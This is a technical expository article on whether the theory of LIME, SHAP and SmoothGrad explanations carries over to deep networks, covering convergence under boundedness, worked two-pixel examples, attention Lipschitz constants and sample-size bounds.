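# Whether the theory of sampling-based explanation methods carries over to deep networks

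## How sampling-based explanations work, and what has to carry over

A sampling-based explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score. A feature might be a word in a document, a patch of a photograph or a column of a table. To compute the scores, a program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and combines the results. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad all work this way. People use these methods because nobody can tell why a deep neural network made a prediction by inspecting the network, which passes its input through many layers of simple operations governed by millions of numbers.

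Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain the predictions of any classifier, and one of their demonstrations used Inception, Google's image-recognition network. LIME is still in wide use, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes. The mathematical analysis came later and covers far fewer kinds of models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what LIME returns for linear functions, for products of one-feature functions, and for models such as decision trees that cut the input space into boxes. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, did the same for linear functions of the pixels and for small detectors that activate when a fixed set of pixels is bright. LIME is rarely needed for a linear function,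 because the coefficients already explain it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write that guarantees exist only for simple decision functions and that it is unclear whether similar ones hold for complex models.

Garreau and von Luxburg start with linear models because, they argue, a method that cannot explain a linear model should not be trusted on a deep network. This test is good for ruling methods out, but passing it is weaker evidence that a method works, because the method can still fail on everything more complicated.

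### LIME on an image

Suppose a network labels a photograph as a lion, and let $f$ be the probability it assigns to that label. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, LIME's public code first divides the photograph into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. The default algorithm treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and groups nearby points. It produced about 60 patches on average for the larger photographs in their experiments.

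LIME then tosses a fair coin for each patch. On heads it keeps the patch, and on tails it paints the patch over with the patch's average colour or a colour the user has picked. The result is a masked input, a copy in which a neutral value replaces some of the features. A string of ones and zeros, $z$, records which patches it kept. LIME makes 1,000 such copies by default and runs the network on each one. It uses only the network's outputs, so it can run on any model.

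The copies do not all count equally. A copy's weight is $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, where $D$ is one minus the square root of the fraction of patches still showing, and $\nu$ is the bandwidth, the setting that decides how quickly a copy loses weight as it departs from the original. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, a copy with a tenth of its patches gone has weight 0.98, a copy with half of them gone 0.50, and a copy with nine tenths gone 0.02. The middle figure matters most, since fair coins make half-erased pictures the norm: with 60 patches, more than nine copies in ten lack between 22 and 38 of them. So "local" is a generous word for what LIME samples. (Ribeiro and colleagues originally described a different draw, in which the number of surviving patches is itself uniformly random. The exact results for images concern the coin-tossing version.)

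Finally LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the network, here a linear function of the zeros and ones:

$$\hat\beta_n=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\bigl(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\beta_1z_{i,1}-\dots-\beta_dz_{i,d}\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th masked copy, $\pi_i$ is its weight, $d$ is the number of patches, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. With 1,000 copies and the default $\lambda=1$, the penalty has little effect, and the theorems assume $\lambda=0$. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of patch $j$. LIME highlights the patches with the largest positive scores, usually five of them.

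For text, the features are words, and LIME deletes some of them. For tables, LIME splits each column into ranges, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. A feature counts as present in a copy when its value falls in the same range as the original's. LIME draws each column independently, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, so the samples lose any correlation between columns.

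Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, patches may be the wrong features for explaining what the model does. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, hiding patches will not reveal this. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though a poor fit between the surrogate and the model on the samples is some evidence of this.

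Two runs of LIME on the same input draw different random samples, so they return different scores. The limit explanation is the set of scores that a method would return with infinitely many samples, and the sampling error is the distance between a finite run's scores and that limit. The limit explanation depends only on the model, the input and the settings, while the sampling error also depends on which samples were drawn.

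### Shapley values and averaged gradients

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its scores from the theory of cooperative games. Let $v(C)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $C$ are present. Put the $q$ features in some order, switch them on one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $j$ comes on. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $q!$ orderings:

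$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{q!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(C_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\})-v(C_{\pi,j})\bigr]$$

where $C_{\pi,j}$ holds the features that come before $j$ in the ordering $\pi$. Lloyd Shapley proved that no other division of the output meets four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. Since the number of orderings explodes with $q$, permutation sampling draws a manageable number of them at random and averages over those. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), this works well for small or nearly linear models, while a regression gives much more accurate estimates on a non-linear model such as a dense decision tree over ten features.

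That regression is KernelSHAP. It follows LIME's recipe of random masks, a model query for each, and a weighted linear fit, with a different weight for a mask that keeps $k$ of the $q$ features:

$$\frac{q-1}{\binom{q}{k}\,k\,(q-k)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with a surrogate that must match the model exactly on the full input and on the empty one, the coefficients are the Shapley values. As Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) explain in *Shapley Values*, the equivalence is exact when the fit uses every mask, but in practice KernelSHAP samples them. Its weights differ from LIME's more than the shared procedure suggests. With 60 features, the 60 masks that keep a single feature have a total weight of 1, while the far more numerous masks that keep exactly 30 have a total weight of about 0.07. LIME flips a coin for each feature, so its masks almost always keep close to 30.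 The two methods can therefore give different scores for the same network and picture.

A Shapley value also depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices: insert a fixed reference value, average the output over values drawn from a reference distribution, or average only over values that fit with the features still present. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the last of these choices, then simplify it by assuming that the features are independent and, optionally, that the model is linear. The linearity assumption lets them plug in the average value of a missing feature instead of averaging the outputs. Both calculations give the same result when the model is linear, but on a deep network the output at an average input is generally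 not the average output, so the explanation can rest on an assumption of linearity before any sampling starts.

SmoothGrad needs more access to the model than the other methods do, because it works with gradients: for each pixel, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image, compute the gradient at the noisy copy, and average over many copies:

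$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad* found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 noisy copies changed them little. The limit explanation is the average gradient under Gaussian noise centered on the input. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some copies have pixel values outside the allowed range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to these copies.

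*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats each of these procedures as a way of fitting a simpler function to the model near an input. They differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the error of the fit.

### Why a deep network is a harder case

The limit explanations of LIME and SHAP consist of averages of the model's output over masked copies of the input. For a linear function, we can calculate these averages by hand, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. We can also do this for detectors and trees, because a detector is a product of yes-or-no tests, a tree is a sum of such products, and the probabilities of independent coin tosses multiply. A deep network instead feeds the output of each layer into the next and applies a nonlinear function at every unit, so in general the averages have no closed formula. Computing them by going through every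 mask is also infeasible, because 60 patches allow about $10^{18}$ masks.

Composition also produces interactions, where the joint effect of several features on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. A pixel detector has interactions because it fires only if all its pixels are bright, but the mathematician who defined it knows which pixels those are. In a trained network, any group of patches might interact.

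A network's gradient can also change sharply between nearly identical images. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's colours varied widely. Typical networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the function has kinks. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the gradient of InceptionV3, a later version of the Inception network, can instead flatten out where the network is very confident. The slope at the input then doesn't indicate what happens when patches are removed.

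### Convergence, meaning and reach

"The theory carries over" could mean three things, and they need separate evidence.

One result that has to carry over is convergence, meaning that the scores approach a limit explanation as the number of perturbed copies of the input grows. The proofs for LIME assume little more about the model than that its output is bounded.

The meaning of the settled scores also has to carry over, because a user may read them in the way that is correct for a simple model. On a linear model, a patch's LIME score is exactly the amount by which the output falls when LIME paints over that patch, whatever the bandwidth. People who look at highlighted patches on a photograph probably read them in much this way.

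The last is reach, which means that a user can learn something about the model's behaviour on other inputs from the explanation of one prediction. People rely on this more than they may notice. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a decision of a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host". They concluded that nobody should trust the classifier. That conclusion covers every post the classifier might be given, but it started from the explanation of one post. They also checked the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

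An image with two pixels, A and B, is enough to distinguish the claims. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, both pixels are 1 in the input, and masking sets a pixel to 0. When the bandwidth is very large, all copies get the same weight, and Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for the limit explanation gives each pixel the average output with that pixel kept minus the average output with it masked. With only two features, these values equal the Shapley values.

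| Model | Both kept | Only A kept | Only B kept | Neither kept | Limit scores of A and B | Output at A = 0.5, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: 0.5A + 0.5B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Minimum: the smaller of A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Match: 1 minus the gap between A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Dip: 0.5A + 0.5B − 2A(1 − A)B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

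The match model's scores converge, but they don't show what masking a pixel does. The model's output stays between 0 and 1, and with enough samples the scores settle on zero for both pixels. On a linear model, a zero score would mean that masking the pixel doesn't change the output. Here, masking either pixel alone changes the output from 1 to 0. The scores are zero because pixel A raises the output when B is present and lowers it by the same amount when B is absent, so the two effects cancel in the average. SmoothGrad also returns zero, since the derivative is +1 for half the noisy copies and −1 for the other half. Two ReLU units are enough to build this model. The minimum model has a milder form of the same problem, because its scores match those of the sum model even though masking one pixel removes the whole output instead of half. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports a related problem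 for a model that follows different formulas in different regions, where both LIME and local Shapley values struggle to find the variables that matter locally.

The dip model agrees with the sum model on all four masked copies, so a score of 0.5 still means that masking the pixel lowers the output by exactly 0.5, but the scores no longer support predictions for other inputs. If a user knows that the sum model is linear, the two scores and the output at the input determine the whole function, and the user can correctly predict 0.75 for a picture with A at 0.5 and B at 1. The dip model's output there is 0.25. More LIME samples would not reveal the difference, because for this input LIME only sets pixels to 0 or 1. SmoothGrad would detect this particular dip, but a network can just as well have one where the noise rarely lands. Since both models have the same scores, the prediction of 0.75 is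 justified by the function class, the set of functions to which the user knows the model belongs before seeing any explanation.

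## Why the convergence theorems cover deep networks on bounded inputs

Convergence is the easiest of the three claims to carry over to deep networks, because the theorems about it require only that the model be bounded, meaning that its output stays between two fixed numbers on every input the sampler can produce. Linear functions and decision trees are used only in the later step of calculating what the scores converge to.

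### Two theorems with one condition on the model

Garreau and von Luxburg prove their theorem for tables. LIME draws its samples from a box that runs, in each column, from the smallest to the largest value in the training data, and it cuts each column's span into $p$ ranges. Suppose that $|f(x)|\le M$ everywhere in this box, and that the input itself lies in the box. Pick a tolerance $\varepsilon$ smaller than $M$ and a failure probability $\eta$. Then there is a fixed vector $\beta^f$, the limit explanation, such that the scores $\hat\beta_n$ from $n$ samples land within $\varepsilon$ of it with probability at least $1-\eta$, provided that

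$$n\ \ge\ \max\left\{\frac{2^{12}M\,d^4p^4e^{1/\nu^2}}{c^{2d}\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{2^{15}M^2d^7p^8e^{2/\nu^2}}{c^{4d}\varepsilon^2}\right\}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

Here $d$ is the number of columns, $\nu$ is the bandwidth and $c=\frac1p+(1-\frac1p)e^{-1/2\nu^2}$. (In the tabular version, each column whose value leaves the input's range multiplies the sample's weight by $e^{-1/2\nu^2}$.)

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui prove the same kind of statement. Now $d$ is the number of patches, $M$ bounds the model on all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the requirement is

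$$n\ \ge\ \max\left\{2^{15}d^4e^{2/\nu^2},\ \frac{2^{21}d^7\max(M,M^2)\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) gives a third version, in which $d$ is the number of distinct words in the document.

These formulas depend on the model only through $M$, so they don't include the number of layers, the number of parameters or the smoothness of $f$. The required $n$ can be enormous, but it is finite for every bounded model.

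### The proof in three steps

The first step writes down the solution of the least-squares problem. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row per sample, each row a 1 followed by the sample's ones and zeros. Let $W$ hold the weights on its diagonal, and let $y$ list the model's outputs. Without the penalty term, the scores are

$$\hat\beta_n=\hat\Sigma_n^{-1}\hat\Gamma_n,\qquad \hat\Sigma_n=\tfrac1n Z^\top WZ,\qquad \hat\Gamma_n=\tfrac1n Z^\top Wy$$

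Both $\hat\Sigma_n$ and $\hat\Gamma_n$ are averages over the samples. The entries of $\hat\Sigma_n$ measure how often patches are left unmasked, singly and in pairs, with each sample counted by its weight. $\hat\Sigma_n$ does not depend on the model's outputs, so given the same samples, it is the same for a linear function as for a network with a billion parameters. Only $\hat\Gamma_n$ depends on the outputs. It contains $d+1$ numbers: the weighted average output and, for each patch, the same average with the output counted as zero whenever that patch is masked.

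The second step shows that both averages converge to their expected values. The samples are independent, and the entries of $\hat\Sigma_n$ average numbers between 0 and 1, while those of $\hat\Gamma_n$ average numbers between $-M$ and $M$. Hoeffding's inequality therefore limits the probability of a large error in either average. For $n$ independent values between $-M$ and $M$, the average differs from its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-nt^2/2M^2}$. This is the only part of the proof that depends on how the model behaves, and it depends only on $M$.

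The third step inverts the expected matrix, $\Sigma$. Small errors in a matrix can become large errors in its inverse, so it isn't enough that $\hat\Sigma_n$ approaches $\Sigma$. Garreau and Mardaoui compute $\Sigma^{-1}$ exactly and show that it stretches no vector by more than a factor of $8de^{1/\nu^2}$. Once $\hat\Sigma_n$ is close enough to $\Sigma$, they can combine everything in one inequality:

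$$\lVert\hat\beta_n-\beta^f\rVert\le 2\lVert\Sigma^{-1}\rVert\,\lVert\hat\Gamma_n-\Gamma\rVert+2\lVert\Sigma^{-1}\rVert^2\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert\,\lVert\hat\Sigma_n-\Sigma\rVert$$

where $\Gamma$ is the expected value of $\hat\Gamma_n$ and $\beta^f=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma$. Both terms on the right shrink as $n$ grows.

The minimum model from the two-pixel example, whose output is 1 when both pixels survive and 0 on the other three masks, is small enough to work through by hand. With a very large bandwidth every weight is 1. Each pixel survives half the time and both survive a quarter of the time, so

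$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac14&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2&-2\\-2&4&0\\-2&0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14\\ \tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying gives an intercept of $-\frac14$ and a score of $\frac12$ for each pixel, as in the earlier table. For any other two-pixel model, only $\Gamma$ changes.

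The theorems omit the penalty $\lambda$ that LIME uses in practice, but including it doesn't change the limit. The penalty replaces $\hat\Sigma_n$ with $\hat\Sigma_n+\frac{\lambda}{n}I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and for a fixed $\lambda$ the extra term goes to zero as $n$ grows. The theorems also don't cover feature selection, an optional stage in which LIME discards some features before fitting the surrogate.

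### Why an ordinary network is bounded

There are three separate reasons why a deep network meets the condition, and any one of them will do.

The most general argument that a network's output is bounded uses compactness. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed box of finite size has a largest and a smallest value. Networks are compositions of weighted sums and functions such as ReLU and softmax, which are all continuous, so the network is continuous too. Working through the layers also gives an explicit, if crude, bound. If no input to a unit exceeds $B$ in absolute value, then the absolute value of the unit's weighted sum can't exceed $B$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, plus the absolute value of its bias. ReLU never increases the absolute value of a number, so the largest of these bounds in a layer can be used as $B$ for the next.

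The match model, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)-\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$, has bounded output only because its pixels lie between 0 and 1. If they could take any value, the output would fall without limit as the difference between $A$ and $B$ grew.

A model can be defined everywhere on a box computed from a finite training set and still be unbounded, so Garreau and von Luxburg slightly understate their condition when they remark that it essentially requires only that the model be well-defined. For example, the function equal to $1/x$ for positive $x$ and to 0 at $x=0$ is defined everywhere between 0 and 1 but has no bound. Continuity rules out such cases. Decision trees aren't continuous, but they are bounded because they return only finitely many values.

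The argument is shorter for classifiers because $f$ is the probability of one class, as in the lion photograph example. So $M=1$ for any architecture, whether or not the network has been trained.

Images and text allow an even weaker condition. Once LIME has fixed the $d$ patches and the replacement colours, it can produce only $2^d$ different pictures. Any model that returns a finite number on each of them is bounded, with $M$ equal to the largest of those numbers in size. The model could be wildly discontinuous, or a table of arbitrary entries. Garreau and Mardaoui state their theorem for a model bounded on all images, but the step of the proof that involves the model's outputs uses the bound only on images that LIME can actually sample. (The argument guarantees only that this $M$ exists, but convergence needs nothing more.)

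The finite-mask argument is especially useful for text. Mardaoui and Garreau assume a model that reads a document as a TF-IDF vector, a list of word counts in which rare words count for more, scaled to length 1. They require $f$ to be bounded on the sphere of such vectors. Modern language models instead read a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But a document with $d$ distinct words still has at most $2^d$ versions with words deleted, so a language model that returns a finite number on each one is bounded on LIME's samples. The argument also covers the empty document, which LIME sometimes produces by deleting every word. The theorem's condition leaves this case out because the empty document has no vector of length 1.

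For tables, by contrast, LIME draws a fresh value from a continuous range in each column, so the samples can fall anywhere in the box formed by those ranges. The convergence argument then has to rely on compactness or on bounded outputs such as probabilities.

SHAP also benefits from boundedness, though not through these theorems. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that their setting doesn't cover KernelSHAP's weights. Permutation sampling, however, needs no matrix, and it averages changes in output that are never larger than $2M$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly.

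### Unbounded models can converge too

Boundedness is sufficient for convergence, but it isn't necessary. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the first theoretical paper on LIME, dealt with linear functions on all of $d$-dimensional space, which are unbounded unless they are constant. The version of LIME in that paper draws samples from a Gaussian centred on a point $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$ in every direction, so no bounded region contains all possible samples.

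The scores converge anyway, because Gaussian samples rarely go far. Take $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, one of the paper's own examples. Under standard Gaussian samples, its output is itself Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 14. The output has no upper limit, yet it exceeds 71 in size less than once in a million samples. Values that are so rare have little influence on an average. In place of a bound involving $M$, the paper proves that with probability at least $1-\eta$ the sampling error is at most a constant times

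$$\max\bigl(\sigma\lVert\nabla f\rVert,\ f(\tilde\mu)+\tilde\sigma\lVert\nabla f\rVert\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

The point $\tilde\mu$ lies between $\mu$ and the input, and $\tilde\sigma$ is a scale that depends on $\sigma$ and the bandwidth. The important quantity is now the slope $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ multiplied by the spread of the samples. In the paper's experiment with this function and ten features, the scores clustered around the predicted limits across 20 runs of 10,000 samples each, including around zero for the eight features the function does not depend on.

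A standard theorem about Gaussian variables extends the tail argument from linear functions to any function with bounded slope, including every ReLU network. Some condition on the function is still necessary, because for $f(x)=e^{x^2}$ and standard Gaussian samples, the expected output is infinite and the average of the outputs doesn't converge to a finite value. Ordinary network layers grow much more slowly than this function.

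### Inputs, scores and noise that strain the condition

The tabular theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the training-data box, a case Garreau and von Luxburg leave to future work. Suppose the training data for a loan model contain incomes between 20,000 and 90,000, and an applicant earns 150,000. As Garreau and von Luxburg describe the algorithm, no range contains this income, so LIME cannot determine which samples share the applicant's range. A program could work around this by using the top range. The samples would still come from inside the box, and the scores would still converge. But tabular LIME's limit depends only on which ranges the input falls in, so the applicant would receive the same explanation as someone earning, say, 85,000 who matches in every other column, regardless of how the model behaves at 150,000.

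Before a classifier converts its outputs to probabilities, it computes an unrestricted number for each class, called a logit. The logits of a continuous network are bounded on a bounded input space, but their bound $M$ may be large, and the required sample size grows with $M^2$. If logits range from $-20$ to 20 and the tolerance stays at 0.01, the theorem requires 400 times as many samples as it does for probabilities.

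Much of this sample requirement comes from the choice of units. LIME without the penalty is linear in the model, so multiplying the outputs by 20 multiplies both the finite-sample scores and their limits by 20. A tolerance of 0.2 on the logits therefore requires the same $n$ as a tolerance of 0.01 on outputs between $-1$ and 1. (By the same reasoning, one can rescale any model to $M=1$ before applying the image theorem, and so replace $\max(M,M^2)$ by $M^2$.) Adding a constant to every output changes only the intercept, so logits between 90 and 110 are no harder to explain than logits between $-10$ and 10. Logarithms of probabilities need more care, because a program that rounds a tiny probability to zero before taking its logarithm gets minus infinity, and a single such sample makes the average unusable.

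SmoothGrad's noise almost always pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. Suppose the image is uniformly mid-grey, at InceptionV3's input size of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range. Each value has less than a one in a thousand chance of leaving the range, but the image has 268,203 values, so a typical noisy copy has about 230 outside it. An image with white or black areas would have far more. A bound on the network's output over valid images therefore doesn't cover SmoothGrad's samples. SmoothGrad also averages the network's gradients, so the bound would have to be on those rather than on the output.

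### Bounded output and bounded slope

The Lipschitz constant is the usual measure of how steep a function can get. It is the largest possible change in the output per unit of change in the input. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ if $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\lVert x-y\rVert$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$.

Boundedness and Lipschitz continuity don't imply each other. The function $f(x)=x$ on the whole real line has slope 1 everywhere but is unbounded. A detector that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is bounded but has no finite Lipschitz constant. Even a continuous function on a closed box can have unbounded slope. For example, $\sqrt{x}$ stays between 0 and 1 on $[0,1]$, but its slope grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

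The distinction matters for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their self-attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, using weights that depend on the dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, under any of the usual ways of measuring distance. When one token's vector is zero, some of the layer's slopes grow in proportion to the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit.

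Three tokens described by single numbers, $t$, $r$ and $-r$, are enough to see this. With all the learned multipliers set to 1, the layer replaces the first token by

$$y(t)=\frac{e^{tr}\,r-e^{-tr}\,r+e^{t^2}\,t}{e^{tr}+e^{-tr}+e^{t^2}}$$

At $t=0$ the three weights are equal and the output is 0. A slight increase in $t$ shifts weight from $-r$ to $r$. A larger $r$ makes this shift faster and puts the values being averaged further apart. The slope at zero is $(2r^2+1)/3$, which is 1 for $r=1$, 67 for $r=10$ and 6,667 for $r=100$. Because the output is an average, it stays between $-r$ and $r$ as long as $t$ does. So the slope grows with the square of $r$, while the bound on the output grows only in proportion to $r$.

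If the tokens have to stay inside a ball of fixed radius, the Lipschitz constant is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) relies on a bound of this kind that Castin, Ablin and Peyré proved in 2024, and argues that the restriction matters little in practice because real input spaces are finite. This is plausible for language models, which choose each token from a fixed vocabulary and so start from finitely many token vectors. But according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, so the constant for a long document may still be very large. Another option is to change the layer. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020), Kim and colleagues obtained a uniform bound on unbounded inputs with a variant that computes its weights from the distances between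 tokens.

LIME's convergence doesn't depend on the network's slopes, because its proof uses only the outputs. A transformer that classifies text has $M=1$ however steep its attention layers are. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its convergence does depend on the slopes. A ReLU network's slopes stay below a finite limit, even outside the pixel box, so the average gradient converges by the same argument as before. A single attention layer's slopes have no such limit, but they grow no faster than the square of the input's size. Gaussian noise makes large values rare enough for the expected gradient to exist. The law of large numbers then gives convergence, though without the rate that Hoeffding's inequality gives for bounded quantities.

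### What boundedness leaves open

Boundedness does provide some stability when the model changes. Garreau and von Luxburg show that if two bounded models $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than $\delta$ on the training-data box, their limit explanations differ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d(9d+4p^2)}\;e^{1/2\nu^2}}{p-1}\,\delta$$

With ten columns, four ranges per column and the default bandwidth, the factor in front of $\delta$ is about 14. So if compressing a network changes no output by more than 0.01, the whole vector of limit scores moves by at most about 0.14. The bound might also let us transfer results from simple models to a network, if we can find a tree that stays close to the network over the whole box. But the tree has to be close everywhere LIME samples, including combinations of column values that never occur in the data.

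Boundedness alone gives no matching guarantee when the input changes. If the model's output changes sharply between two photographs that look identical, and between their masked copies, their limit explanations can be entirely different. A small Lipschitz constant would prevent this by keeping the outputs on corresponding masked copies close together, provided LIME divides both photographs into the same patches.

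Bounding the inputs doesn't make the limit easy to interpret either, and some negative results about what explanations can reveal still hold. A model could ignore the content of a picture and return 0 or 1 according to a coin toss, made once for each possible picture and then stored. Its output is bounded, so LIME's scores converge. With 60 patches and a large bandwidth, each limit score is the difference between two averages, each over about $6\times10^{17}$ stored coin tosses, and is typically around a billionth. As with the match model, scores near zero don't mean that masking has no effect, since masking any one patch here changes the answer about half the time.

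## How many samples convergence takes

For a bounded model, LIME's scores converge as the number of samples grows, but a user who runs LIME on a photograph stops after 1,000 masked copies. The theorems greatly overestimate how many copies are needed, so taken literally they imply that 1,000 is far too few. A simpler calculation gives a usable estimate.

### The sample sizes the theorems require

Take a photograph that LIME has divided into 72 patches, with the default bandwidth of 0.25 and a network whose output is a probability, so that $M=1$. Suppose the user wants a total error (the length of the vector of errors in all the coefficients) below 0.1, with a 5% chance of failure. Leaving out the numerical constant, the image theorem requires

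$$\frac{d^7e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}=\frac{72^7\,e^{64}}{0.1^2}\log 11{,}520\approx 6\times10^{43}$$

samples. The constant is $2^{21}$, which raises the figure to about $10^{50}$. But 72 patches allow only $2^{72}$ different masked copies, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Long before reaching the required sample size, a program could run the network on every possible copy and compute the limit explanation exactly.

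The tabular theorem does better, though not by enough to help anyone. With 13 columns, four ranges per column and the same tolerances, the default bandwidth is $\nu=\sqrt{0.75\times13}\approx3.1$, which makes $c\approx0.963$. The larger of the theorem's two terms is then

$$\frac{2^{15}\cdot13^7\cdot4^8\cdot e^{2/\nu^2}}{c^{52}\cdot0.1^2}\log 2{,}080\approx 9\times10^{20}$$

LIME draws 5,000 samples by default. Garreau and von Luxburg identify small bandwidths as the theorem's main weakness and call the theorem "quite satisfactory" for LIME in normal use. That is fair if the theorem is meant to justify studying the limit explanation. But it gives no useful guidance on how many samples to draw, even at the default bandwidth.

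### Why the image bound is so loose

The exponential factor comes from the proof, not from tiny weights on most samples. To show that the matrix $\Sigma$ can be inverted safely, Garreau and Mardaoui use a lower bound on the weights that holds for every mask. The lowest weight, $e^{-8}$ or about 0.0003, belongs to the picture with every patch erased, which LIME draws once in $5\times10^{21}$ samples. Most of LIME's samples are about half erased, and at the default bandwidth their weights are close to 0.50.

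From this worst case they conclude that $\Sigma^{-1}$ stretches no vector by more than $8de^{1/\nu^2}$, which is about $5\times10^9$ here. Working out $\Sigma$ for 72 patches from the weights LIME actually assigns gives a true maximum of about 170. The gap matters so much because the error inequality contains the square of this number, and Hoeffding's inequality squares it again. Putting 170 into the same proof lowers the requirement by thirty powers of ten, to about $10^{20}$. The rest of the slack comes from treating every entry of the matrix and the vector as if all their errors pointed in the worst direction at once. (In the tabular example the weights account for only a factor of nine, so almost all the excess there is of this other kind.)

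Another proof gives a much smaller number for a close relative of LIME. When all samples have equal weight, a patch's limit score is what game theorists call its Banzhaf value. A program can estimate it without a regression: multiply each output by 2 if the patch was kept and by −2 if it was masked, then average. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, analyse this estimator with an inequality that bounds the whole error vector at once. If the outputs never exceed $C$ in size, then

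$$n\ge\frac{16\,d\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac2\eta$$

samples are enough. Subtracting one half from every probability leaves the limit scores unchanged and makes $C=\frac12$. With 72 patches and the earlier tolerances, the requirement is about 106,000 samples. That is still a lot of network calls for one photograph, but it is a proven figure for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, and it uses the same coin-toss masks as LIME.

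### The standard error of one score

Users mostly look at individual patches, so the more useful quantity is the standard error of one score, the typical distance between the score from a single run and its limit. Suppose again that the weights are equal. Let $r$ be the residual, the part of the model's output that the limit surrogate fails to match on a given mask, and let $\sigma_r$ be its root-mean-square size over all masks. About half the samples keep patch $j$ and half mask it. Once the regression has accounted for the other patches, the score compares the average of $n/2$ noisy values with the average of $n/2$ others. For large $n$ its standard error is therefore

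$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n/2}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n/2}}=\frac{2\sigma_r}{\sqrt n}$$

Numbers between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, and the residuals from a fitted surrogate vary no more than that. So the standard error is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.032 for 1,000 samples. Accounting for the unequal weights and the number of fitted coefficients raises this bound only to about 0.033. At the default bandwidth, the weights reduce accuracy about as much as discarding 4% of the samples, and fitting 73 coefficients to 1,000 samples reduces it a little more.

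The two-pixel models show that the standard error grows with the residual, the gap between a model and its linear surrogate. The sum model is linear, so its residual is zero and LIME finds the exact scores once it has sampled three different masks. The minimum model differs from its surrogate by one quarter on every mask, which gives a standard error of 0.016 at 1,000 samples. The match model's surrogate is the constant one half, so its residual is one half on every mask and its standard error at 1,000 samples is 0.032, the maximum possible.

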